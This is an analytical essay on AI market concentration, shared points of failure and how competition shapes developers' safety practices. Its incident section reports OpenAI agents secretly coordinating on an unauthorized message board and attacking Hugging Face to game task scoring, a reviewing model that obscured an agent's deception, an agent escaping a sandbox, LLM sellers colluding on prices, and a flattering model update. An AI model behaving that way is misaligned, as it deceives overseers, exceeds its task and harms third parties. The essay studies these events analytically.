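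Studies of older pricing algorithms that do keep learning give mixed results. Bichler and colleagues paired seven of them in every combination, and 25 of the 28 pairings ended at competitive prices after ten million rounds. But pairs that learned only from their own profits, or through trial and error, typically took about 600,000 rounds to reach those prices, which is more than a year at one price change a minute. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that sellers using Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each price from experience, can lock in high prices permanently. Such collusion can be fragile because each algorithm has adapted to particular rivals, so a new competitor may disrupt it. Large language models that update their weights might settle on either competitive or high prices.

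A single owner could fix poor teamwork more easily than a market could, because it could name a safety lead and give every copy the same priorities. But several of the remedies in *Worse Together* require only control of the shared resource. For example, a booking platform could make every firm's agent read its messages before paying. Poor teamwork is hardest for a market to fix when agents meet in a shared workspace that nobody has been asked to manage.

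Single ownership helps customers much less when the problem is price. In Lee's market, four Claude sellers charged 1.91 on average, while one owner of all four businesses would earn the most by charging 2.05. When separate firms own the sellers, a regulator can at least try to restore competition. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, a written ban on collusion reduced severe cases only from 50% to 44%, but automatic monitoring with fines and suspensions reduced them to 5.6%. Real regulators would need new powers to copy this, because the law generally permits high prices that arise without communication or an agreement. They would also need to watch for coordination outside markets, even among agents owned by one company, such as the OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026.

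## What deployed systems show about dependence and shared failure

Researchers choose how many sellers a simulated market has. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that in the real market, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supplied 88% of the model access that businesses used in late 2025.

### Three large suppliers

Surveys differ on which of the three leads. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, found in mid-2025 that Anthropic led with 32% of business use, ahead of OpenAI at 25% and Google at 20%. Another venture firm, a16z, which has invested in OpenAI, found that OpenAI led with about 56% of spending. Use and spending can differ, and the two surveys also had different samples. The a16z survey covered 100 chief information officers at very large companies, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*.

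The surveys agree much more closely on the three companies' combined share. The information officers expected OpenAI to have 53% of the market in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18% each, for a total of 89%, almost the same as Menlo's.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the squares. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. Menlo's mid-2025 shares give at least 2,131, about as concentrated as a market of four or five equal firms. The officers' projection gives at least 3,457, equivalent to about three equal firms. Today's market is therefore closest to a handful of general-purpose rivals, some distance from both a dominant learner and Sutskever's niches. Both sets of market shares are about a year old, and the officers' set was a forecast.

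Many customers already use more than one supplier. In a panel of about 1,000 companies that a16z cites, around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic, so at least about 40% must have used both. But a company that uses one model for customer service and another for programming still has no tested backup for either job.

The model companies depend on even fewer suppliers, as *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) points out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have more than 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure market. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips and the ones Google and Amazon design for themselves. Two of the three model companies are also linked, since Google owns part of Anthropic and rents it chips. A cloud failure stops a model at once, whereas a halt in chip production would leave existing data centers running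 but slow every developer's growth.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had a small share in Menlo's mid-2025 survey, with Meta's Llama at 9% and DeepSeek at 1%. Surveys like this can miss much of these models' influence, because a customer who buys a finished product may not know which model its maker started from.

### Specialist products on borrowed models

Cognition's coding model SWE-2.1 started as a model from Moonshot AI. Cursor, a competitor, also built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's, and acknowledged this in March 2026 after a user noticed. A customer who used one company's agent to write code and the other's to review it would be relying on two models descended from Moonshot's. The two aren't copies, because each company trained its own further, and Cursor said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing that went into Composer 2.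 Nobody outside these companies has shown how many of the base models' flaws survived that further training.

Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, is the closest example of Sutskever's litigation specialist. It worked with OpenAI to train a custom model on American case law, adding the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of text. By May 2025, Harvey reported that seven newer models from several developers outperformed its original system on its own legal benchmark, and it began offering models from Anthropic and Google too. Specialization gave Harvey a lead that general progress in AI then erased. The example is imperfect because Sutskever expects a specialist to be protected by continuing to learn from its work, which Harvey's custom model did not do.

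A base developer can also make the specialist version itself. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Claude Gov, which Anthropic supplies to American national security agencies, differs from the commercial Claude. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. In 2025, the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Two versions of a model can therefore behave very differently on sensitive requests and still share any hidden flaws from their common training.

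The number of AI products is therefore a poor guide to the number of independent systems. A hospital group, a bank and an army could each buy from a different specialist and still all depend on the same developer.

### Outages and a bad update

The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, warned that AI could create single points of failure. If hospitals, banks and other critical services all rely on a few general-purpose systems, a bug or security hole in one of those systems could disrupt many services at once. This has already happened on a small scale.

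| Incident | Duration | Who lost service or got a faulty one | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI outage, December 2024 | More than 4 hours | Users of ChatGPT and of OpenAI's developer service | Rival companies' models |
| Cloudflare outage, November 2025 | About 3 hours for most traffic, almost 6 in all | Users of ChatGPT, Claude and many other sites | Services that did not use Cloudflare |
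| Flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About 4 days | ChatGPT users on the default model | Other models, for users who noticed |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | 19 days | All customers of both models | Anthropic's older models and rivals' models |

OpenAI caused the first outage by installing new monitoring software that overloaded the systems managing its servers. Engineers had tested the software on a smaller group of machines without trouble, because the fault appeared only in groups above a certain size. The overload then locked them out of the tools they needed to remove the software. A dominant learner's owner would face the same difficulty with testing on a larger scale, since no test environment would be as big as the deployed system.

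An outage at Cloudflare, which filters and speeds up traffic for a large share of the world's websites, interrupted ChatGPT and Claude at the same time. It began when a configuration file grew too large. Different companies had trained the two models, and neither model had a fault. A customer who kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT would have lost access to both.

Shared suppliers can cancel much of the benefit of having a backup. A service that works 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. If two such services fail independently, both are down at once for about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each service's downtime comes from a supplier they share, that rises to more than four and a half hours.

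The GPT-4o update is closer to the failures one might expect from continual learning. On April 25, 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, OpenAI released a version that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI traced this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it said had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Standard tests looked good, and users who tried the new version in a limited trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

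Testing an update on a small group first catches a fault only if the group dislikes it. Here the group's approval was part of the problem, as with the customer service agent that learned to give refunds. OpenAI restored the previous version in about a day and lost little by doing so, because the weights had been fixed between releases and there was no later learning to discard.

Financial regulators have started to treat model suppliers like other essential infrastructure. According to *The AI Resilience Gap*, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee identified concentration among model and infrastructure providers as a possible systemic risk. Britain's Critical Third Parties regime gives regulators direct powers over suppliers that many financial firms depend on, and the paper predicts that major AI and cloud providers will come under it. This supervision could help a supplier recover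 faster after a failure, but it would not give customers an alternative supplier.

A handful of incidents cannot show how often failures happen. Companies also publish detailed explanations mainly when an outage is too visible to ignore, so a model that gave many businesses the same bad advice for months might never be reported.

### Nineteen days without Anthropic's best models

The longest interruption came from a government order. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026, the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced that it had to disable both models for everyone to comply (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026), presumably because it had no quick way to sort customers by nationality. The programmer Simon Willison had a script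 that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. Willison (2026) reports that the model last replied just before 9:58 p.m. and returned an error a minute later, less than five hours after the order.

How easily people could switch depended on how they used the model. New conversations in Anthropic's own products moved to the user's default model or to the older Opus 4.8, while conversations already running on Fable 5 ended with an error, as 9to5Mac reported. Developers whose software called Fable 5 directly had to switch it to another model. Someone asking for help with a letter might hardly have noticed, but a company with an agent halfway through a long task would have had to start again or finish with a weaker model.

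The government lifted the order on June 30 after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and Fable 5 returned the next day. It now handed some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to Opus 4.8, according to RANE (2026). An ordinary service with 44 hours of downtime a year would take about ten years to be unavailable for as long as Fable 5 was.

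The reason for the order remains disputed. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's security safeguards. It argued that the demonstration it had seen found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. This is Anthropic's account, and the government's letter gave no details. Anthropic also said the model was deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", which may include people who had access but never used it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of its kind, so it doesn't show how often such orders will come.

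The withdrawal was tolerable mainly because substitutes existed, and the closest one came from Anthropic itself. A dominant firm that kept its older models running could protect customers in the same way from an order aimed at one model, but not from an order aimed at the company.

Opus 4.8 could replace Fable 5 within hours partly because neither had the months of experience with each customer that would make a continual learner hard to replace. Switching off a dominant learner would interrupt most of the economy's skilled work, so officials might hesitate to order it even after finding a serious danger.

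Downloaded open-weight models avoid this problem, since a company running its own copy does not need the developer's servers. The same independence makes a dangerous copy hard to recall. Even if Moonshot publishes a corrected model, it cannot make everyone who downloaded the old one replace it.

### Many copies of one model in an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research on the investigation.

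Many of the agents had impossible tasks, so they looked for a way to pass without solving them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Their reasoning showed that they recognized the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected the information to help the group. Some risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the others.

About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of one internal research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. When the attack began, 533 active agents had been using the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined. Even many safety tests of single agents might not have predicted this, because the behavior depended on what the agents told each other.

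The 533 had already spent hours on an unauthorized board, so the 90% is not the chance that any copy of this model would join an attack. The 700 are at most a few percent of all the agents OpenAI launched. At least one agent that learned of the attack judged it malicious and stayed out, so identical weights did not guarantee identical choices.

Participation may have been so high because the agents had nearly the same weights, and so probably similar inclinations, or because they were reading the same messages and facing the same kind of obstacle. METR had no group of different models in the same position, so its investigation cannot separate these causes. However, participation did differ between the two models. Sol accounted for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts that a search linked to the message board, or 10%, but only about 5% of the attackers. On those figures, roughly three in ten Sol agents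 joined the attack, compared with six in ten copies of the internal model. The two models may have had different inclinations, or more Sol agents may just have finished their work before the attack began.

The copies cooperated far better here than the experimental teams that neglected a shared budget or left safety to someone else. One likely reason is that the same trick for fooling the scoring program would have helped every copy, whereas the experimental teams had to divide scarce resources or different jobs. If so, copies of a dominant learner could cooperate poorly on ordinary work but effectively whenever they shared a forbidden goal.

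Having several developers would not rule this out. METR notes that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards, and a collection of specialized AIs would have to communicate to function. Separate ownership would probably make it harder for thousands of agents to find each other unnoticed inside one company's computers. It could also slow an investigation, since each firm would hold only part of the record.

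The investigation itself had to rely on AI to judge AI. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. METR did not catch Sol lying but could not rule it out.

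METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It judged that OpenAI had made no undisclosed removals that were important to its conclusions. But OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded how the behavior arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could not run the internal model because OpenAI had deactivated it. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day as METR. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some matters remained undisclosed.

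OpenAI could easily deactivate the internal model because no customer depended on it. If a dominant learner misbehaved in this way, its owner would have to weigh the danger against stopping millions of people's work.

### The Pentagon, Anthropic and control of a deployed model

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over who decides what a widely used model may do. In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow every lawful use of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. At a meeting in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the government might declare it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions.

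One threat treated Anthropic as a danger, and the other treated it as indispensable. The government chose to exclude the company, and Hegseth had remarked at the meeting that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. Having several suppliers protected the state from a company's veto, but it also made Anthropic's refusal a weak check on the state, which could buy from someone else. If Anthropic had owned a dominant learner, excluding it would have done serious harm to the government, which would more likely have chosen compulsion.

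The more deeply an agency had built Claude into its work, the longer it needed to stop using it. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on February 27. The personnel office blocked access immediately, and the Treasury had removed the models within a week. Military departments, which used Claude in classified systems, had 180 days. Despite the ban, the government was still interested in using the best available system. By April, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it.

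The Pentagon justified the exclusion by warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. On August 27, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that it could. The deployed models were static, and Anthropic could not access them, change them, shut them down or see the military's prompts. A new version had to replace the old one entirely, after the Pentagon and outside cloud companies had tested it. The two restrictions existed only as contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. The court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism.

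A federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on September 25 about a parallel exclusion under another law. It held, by two votes to one, that Hegseth could reasonably worry about overly constrained models shutting down during operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This could happen without a remote switch, because a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests before delivering it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Gregory Katsas had also stressed the model's unpredictability at a hearing in May. But the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model whose workings are opaque, so replacing the supplier would not remove the problem. In October, Anthropic asked the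 full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

Neither side's argument fully describes how control can be divided. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them, and point out that someone can have it at one level and lack it at another. The Pentagon controlled the copies it was running, while Anthropic controlled which requests the next version would refuse.

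Continual learning would shift that balance in a direction that depends on where the learning happened. The Pentagon's memo warned that Claude could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, which was a weak argument about a model with fixed weights. If the military had its own copy of the model that learned from classified work, the Pentagon would own what the copy learned, but Anthropic could not check whether its safety training had survived. If Anthropic instead pooled learning from all its customers and sent out frequent updates, it would gain the continuing influence that the Pentagon feared, and the military would have to test every update or stop receiving them. A court judging a dispute over a continual learner could not rely on the delivered model staying the same, as the California court could.

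## How AI developers have treated safety under competition

In February 2026, Anthropic lost its government business because it kept two restrictions on Claude that other suppliers had not asked for. The same month, it dropped the central promise of its safety policy, partly because its competitors had not made the same promise. Competition affects how developers treat safety, but it does not always lead them to adopt the lowest standard.

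### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The largest developers publish safety frameworks that list dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. Successive versions tie those safeguards more closely to what rivals do.

| Framework | If safeguards are not ready | If a rival goes ahead without them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause training of more powerful models | Rules loosen only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless project |
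| OpenAI, December 2023 | No release above "medium" risk, no further development above "high" | No exception |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Restrict or pause | Anthropic might lower its required safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release of models with "high" capability | OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Delay only if Anthropic leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe | Match or exceed rivals' safety efforts |

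OpenAI attached conditions to its 2025 exception. It would first confirm that the rival had changed the level of risk, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the danger. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic reasoned similarly in 2024 that if another company has already created a danger, one more model adds little to it.

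Even if each firm is right about that, the group could still end up with weak safeguards. Suppose that, without competition, firms would choose safeguard levels spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, and that competition then makes them all drop to just above the weakest. With *n* firms, the weakest level averages 1/(*n* + 1), which is 0.25 for three firms and about 0.02 for 40. Firms building specialized AIs would weaken their safeguards less than this, since poor safeguards on a litigation system give a chip-design company no reason to weaken its own. But they might still weaken safeguards against dangers their systems share, such as hacking.

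Anthropic gave several reasons for its 2026 revision. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. It also said that it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the political climate was hostile to regulation. To offset the weaker promise, it committed to publishing regular risk reports and a plan for improving its safeguards.

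The new condition for delay resembles the result in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a developer can take safety precautions without losing the race only if it is far enough ahead. A dominant learner's owner would always meet the first half of the condition. Whether it met the second half would depend on its own judgment of the risk, and no equally capable rival would exist to dispute that judgment.

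### How long developers wait before release

| Model | Time before release |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI released larger and larger versions over nine months |
| GPT-4, 2023 | About seven months from the end of training |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | About a week for final safety tests |
| o3, 2025 | About three weeks for METR, less than one for some other testers |
| Mythos, 2026 | Four months of internal use |

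The figure for GPT-4o comes from employees who spoke to the *Washington Post*, and the shorter one for o3 from testers who spoke to the *Financial Times*. The rows measure different things, so they don't show a trend. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests faster, and a modest update may need less testing than the first model of its kind. Still, one person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing, so a one-week test would have missed them.

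A long wait before release can also have little to do with caution. A company may not have enough chips to serve a new model, or may prefer to keep it for its own research.

Some delays have put developers at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and took a lead among consumers that it still held years later. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI has an interest in appearing careful, but even a short pause on its best models must have set it back somewhat.

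The US government has asked for a smaller delay. Companies can voluntarily submit advanced models for government tests up to 30 days before release, under an arrangement that officials reviewed with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in August (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*).

The record so far is not a proper test of Patel's prediction that continual learning would make waiting an even greater disadvantage. Anthropic lost users and revenue through its early delay, but its later models could catch up without those users, and by mid-2025 it led Menlo's survey of business customers.

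How much a continual learner would lose by starting late depends on how quickly its errors fall with experience. Suppose two equal systems gain experience at the same steady rate, one starts four months after the other, and errors fall as a power of experience with exponent *a*. When the first has worked for six months and the second for two, the late system makes 12% more errors if *a* is 0.1 and 73% more if *a* is 0.5. When the first has worked for two years, the gaps are only about 2% and 10%. The late system's disadvantage is therefore largest at the start and then shrinks, unless the early system wins customers who find it hard to leave or uses its lead to gather experience faster, both of which Patel expects.

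The closest existing case is a small one, Cursor's model for suggesting a programmer's next edit. In 2025, Cursor described repeatedly retraining the model on which suggestions people accepted and rejected. Each round of releasing a version and collecting data took up to two hours, which left no time for weeks of testing between versions, as Patel's argument would suggest. But a programmer can dismiss a bad suggestion with a keystroke, so Cursor had little reason to wait. A company updating a system that could do serious harm might act differently.

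### When rivals raise standards

Competition can also spread good practices. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He reports a similar effect through customers and the press. He says this influence works best for the leading company, but that leading also speeds up the whole field.

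This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but the spread of safety frameworks is consistent with it. OpenAI published one three months after Anthropic, Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul that month to write their own. Governments were also pressing for the frameworks, so imitation was probably only part of the cause. Looser rules may have spread the same way, since OpenAI added its exception for reckless rivals six months after Anthropic did.

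Recruits can put pressure on a company over safety only if other companies are competing to hire them. If one company employed nearly all the best researchers, a recruit who disliked its safety record would have nowhere better to go. Companies building specialized AIs would have to compete for researchers even if they sold to different customers, so recruits could still put pressure on them.

In the summer of 2025, competitors OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual filters removed. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when unsure, while its own answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but rated OpenAI's o3 as better behaved than Claude Opus 4 in most respects. A firm with only one model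 would have had no comparable system to measure it against. The tests covered models already on sale, so they delayed no releases. They took place while the two companies were disputing OpenAI's commercial use of Claude.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists further ways for labs to cooperate, including reporting near misses, lending each other computing power for safety work, and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Some sharing already happens through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The public knows very little about what the members share.

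Published comparisons have had less visible effects. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, graded seven developers on safety in July 2025. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and a company can lead such a ranking without being safe. Customer demand doesn't reliably favor safety either. Businesses want accurate systems, but the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions, and the first users of an OpenAI update that made GPT-4o more flattering seemed to like it.

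### The 2026 calls for a slower pace

Until 2026, developers that wanted to slow down mostly had to do so alone. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they slow down together. He said he had changed his mind because since the summer AI had been speeding up the development of its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

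He wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and he wanted outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He thought an extra year or two would be far more useful now than in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers by studying them.

The plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, to training as well as to finished models. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and had begun it by November. Inspectors of continual learners would need the same kind of access as these evaluators.

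*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk were among those who responded favorably. Labs can easily agree to slow down together while nobody has said by how much, and endorsing the idea doesn't require a lab to give anything up until a rival also slows.

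On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. They did not specify where to set that limit, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

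One proposal was to measure progress by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts a text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a lower score means better prediction. A common test text would allow comparison between a few general models, but it would work poorly for specialized learners. A system could become dangerously good at biology while its score on general text stayed the same, or even got worse as it forgot other subjects.

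In his November essay, Amodei turned from agreements between companies to law, which would also bind developers that refused to sign an agreement. He proposed requiring risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI self-improvement, and a controlled pace for the most advanced models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If that claim is wrong, a slower pace might only postpone the harm.

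### What the White House accord requires

The agreement that companies signed sets no pace for AI development. President Trump published the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, signed by the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Some coverage, including Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the accord the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

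*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training and use, including whether it gets into other people's computers. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

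The accord is not legally binding, though the signatories said "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called it morally binding and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but rivals can't observe each other's training.

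The White House published the accord's first deadlines on December 3. By the end of 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim for a board committee to hold its first compliance review by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

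Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly drafted the accord after pitching it at a state dinner for China's president. Microsoft and Amazon attended the September meeting but did not sign, as Stan reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). Both had signed the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* in July 2023, when seven companies agreed to internal and external security testing before release.

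Those earlier promises are a guide to how well voluntary ones work. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and co-authors used public disclosures to score 16 companies that had made them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 52%, and the average for protecting model weights was only 17%. Companies may do more than they disclose, particularly on security. The accord's auditors could reduce that uncertainty if they publish their findings.

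### Antitrust law and the number of parties

Antitrust law may be part of the reason that companies agreed to audit each other's models but not to limit their speed. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds outright, including price fixing and dividing up a market, and weigh the harms and benefits of others. Testing each other's models for faults carries little legal risk, but agreeing to release better models more slowly carries much more because it looks like a cartel cutting output.

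A safety motive might not protect an agreement between AI developers from antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids led to dangerous structures. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. An AI agreement could be treated differently if it limited a specific danger and left companies free to compete on everything else, but no court has decided such a case.

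Felstead argues that the mere possibility of prosecution may deter useful cooperation. Anthropic asked for official guidance on such cooperation in 2024. That same year, the federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Felstead suggests new guidance or a law modeled on the existing protection for joint research. Courts must already fully weigh the harms and benefits of joint research ventures, and ventures that register pay ordinary damages instead of triple if they lose.

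Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging" and would need government support. The legally safest route is for the government to impose the limit, since companies are allowed to lobby together for a law and must obey it once it passes.

AI companies could lawfully specialize in different fields if each chose its own field independently, as Sutskever expects, but promising to stay out of each other's fields would be market allocation, which courts condemn outright. Such a promise could ease competitive pressure, but companies could not lawfully make it without an antitrust exemption.

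More parties would also make an agreement less reliable. If each party has a 98% chance of honoring the agreement, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 89% for the accord's six signatories but only 45% for 40 specialists. Evaluators would need to work inside 40 companies. Those companies would find it harder to agree on what counts as going too fast, because progress in litigation and progress in chip design can't be measured on the same scale.

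However, not every specialist would have to join. A company that builds litigation systems doesn't need a promise from one that builds chip-design systems, as long as neither system can do much harm outside its field. And if most specialists build on a few base models, a limit on those models would slow all the specialists that use them. The accord's signatories could set such a limit for products built on their own models, but not for products built on Moonshot's, such as Cognition's.

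### Competition, money, politics and changed beliefs

Anthropic weakened its own commitments in February 2026 and called for a general slowdown in September. Competition had not eased between the two decisions, so it cannot explain both alone. The simplest account is that rivalry made acting alone unattractive throughout, while the events of the summer made the danger seem worse. Other people's views had also changed. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies joined an earlier call, and in September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity.

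Financial interest is a less flattering explanation for the proposed slowdown. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown benefits the leader if every company keeps its place. But OpenAI and SpaceX, which were behind by this account, also supported the idea. They may have shared Amodei's fears, or hoped that a slowdown would hold back the leader more than themselves. Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that OpenAI also postponed its own share offering while it continued its safety work, which is hard to explain by a purely financial motive.

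Politics affected what the companies could do. The White House was more concerned with competition between countries than between companies, and it opposed a slowdown that might let China catch up. Within three weeks, the calls for a slower pace had led to an accord about audits.

No AI developer has had a lasting monopoly, so nobody can compare these companies with one that faced no rivals. The closest available comparison is between OpenAI at two different times. It spent about seven months on GPT-4 when it was clearly ahead, and gave some testers of o3 less than a week when several rivals were close. Competition probably accounts for part of that change. But over the same two years OpenAI became a much larger business, with more products to release and more investors to satisfy, and that could have happened without competition.

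## Evidence on competition and safety from banking, nuclear power and aviation

American governments once shielded banks, nuclear plants and airlines from competition and later removed much of that protection, so researchers could check whether safety changed. They cannot yet make this comparison for AI companies.

### Competition and risk in banking

For decades, American rules limited where banks could open branches and how much interest they could pay depositors. Those limits weakened, other companies began offering similar services, and by the 1980s many more banks were failing. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) attributes the increase in failures to the falling value of a bank's charter, its license to operate. A bank protected from competition can expect years of easy profits, which it loses if it fails. Competition shrinks those profits, so the bank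 has less to lose by failing.

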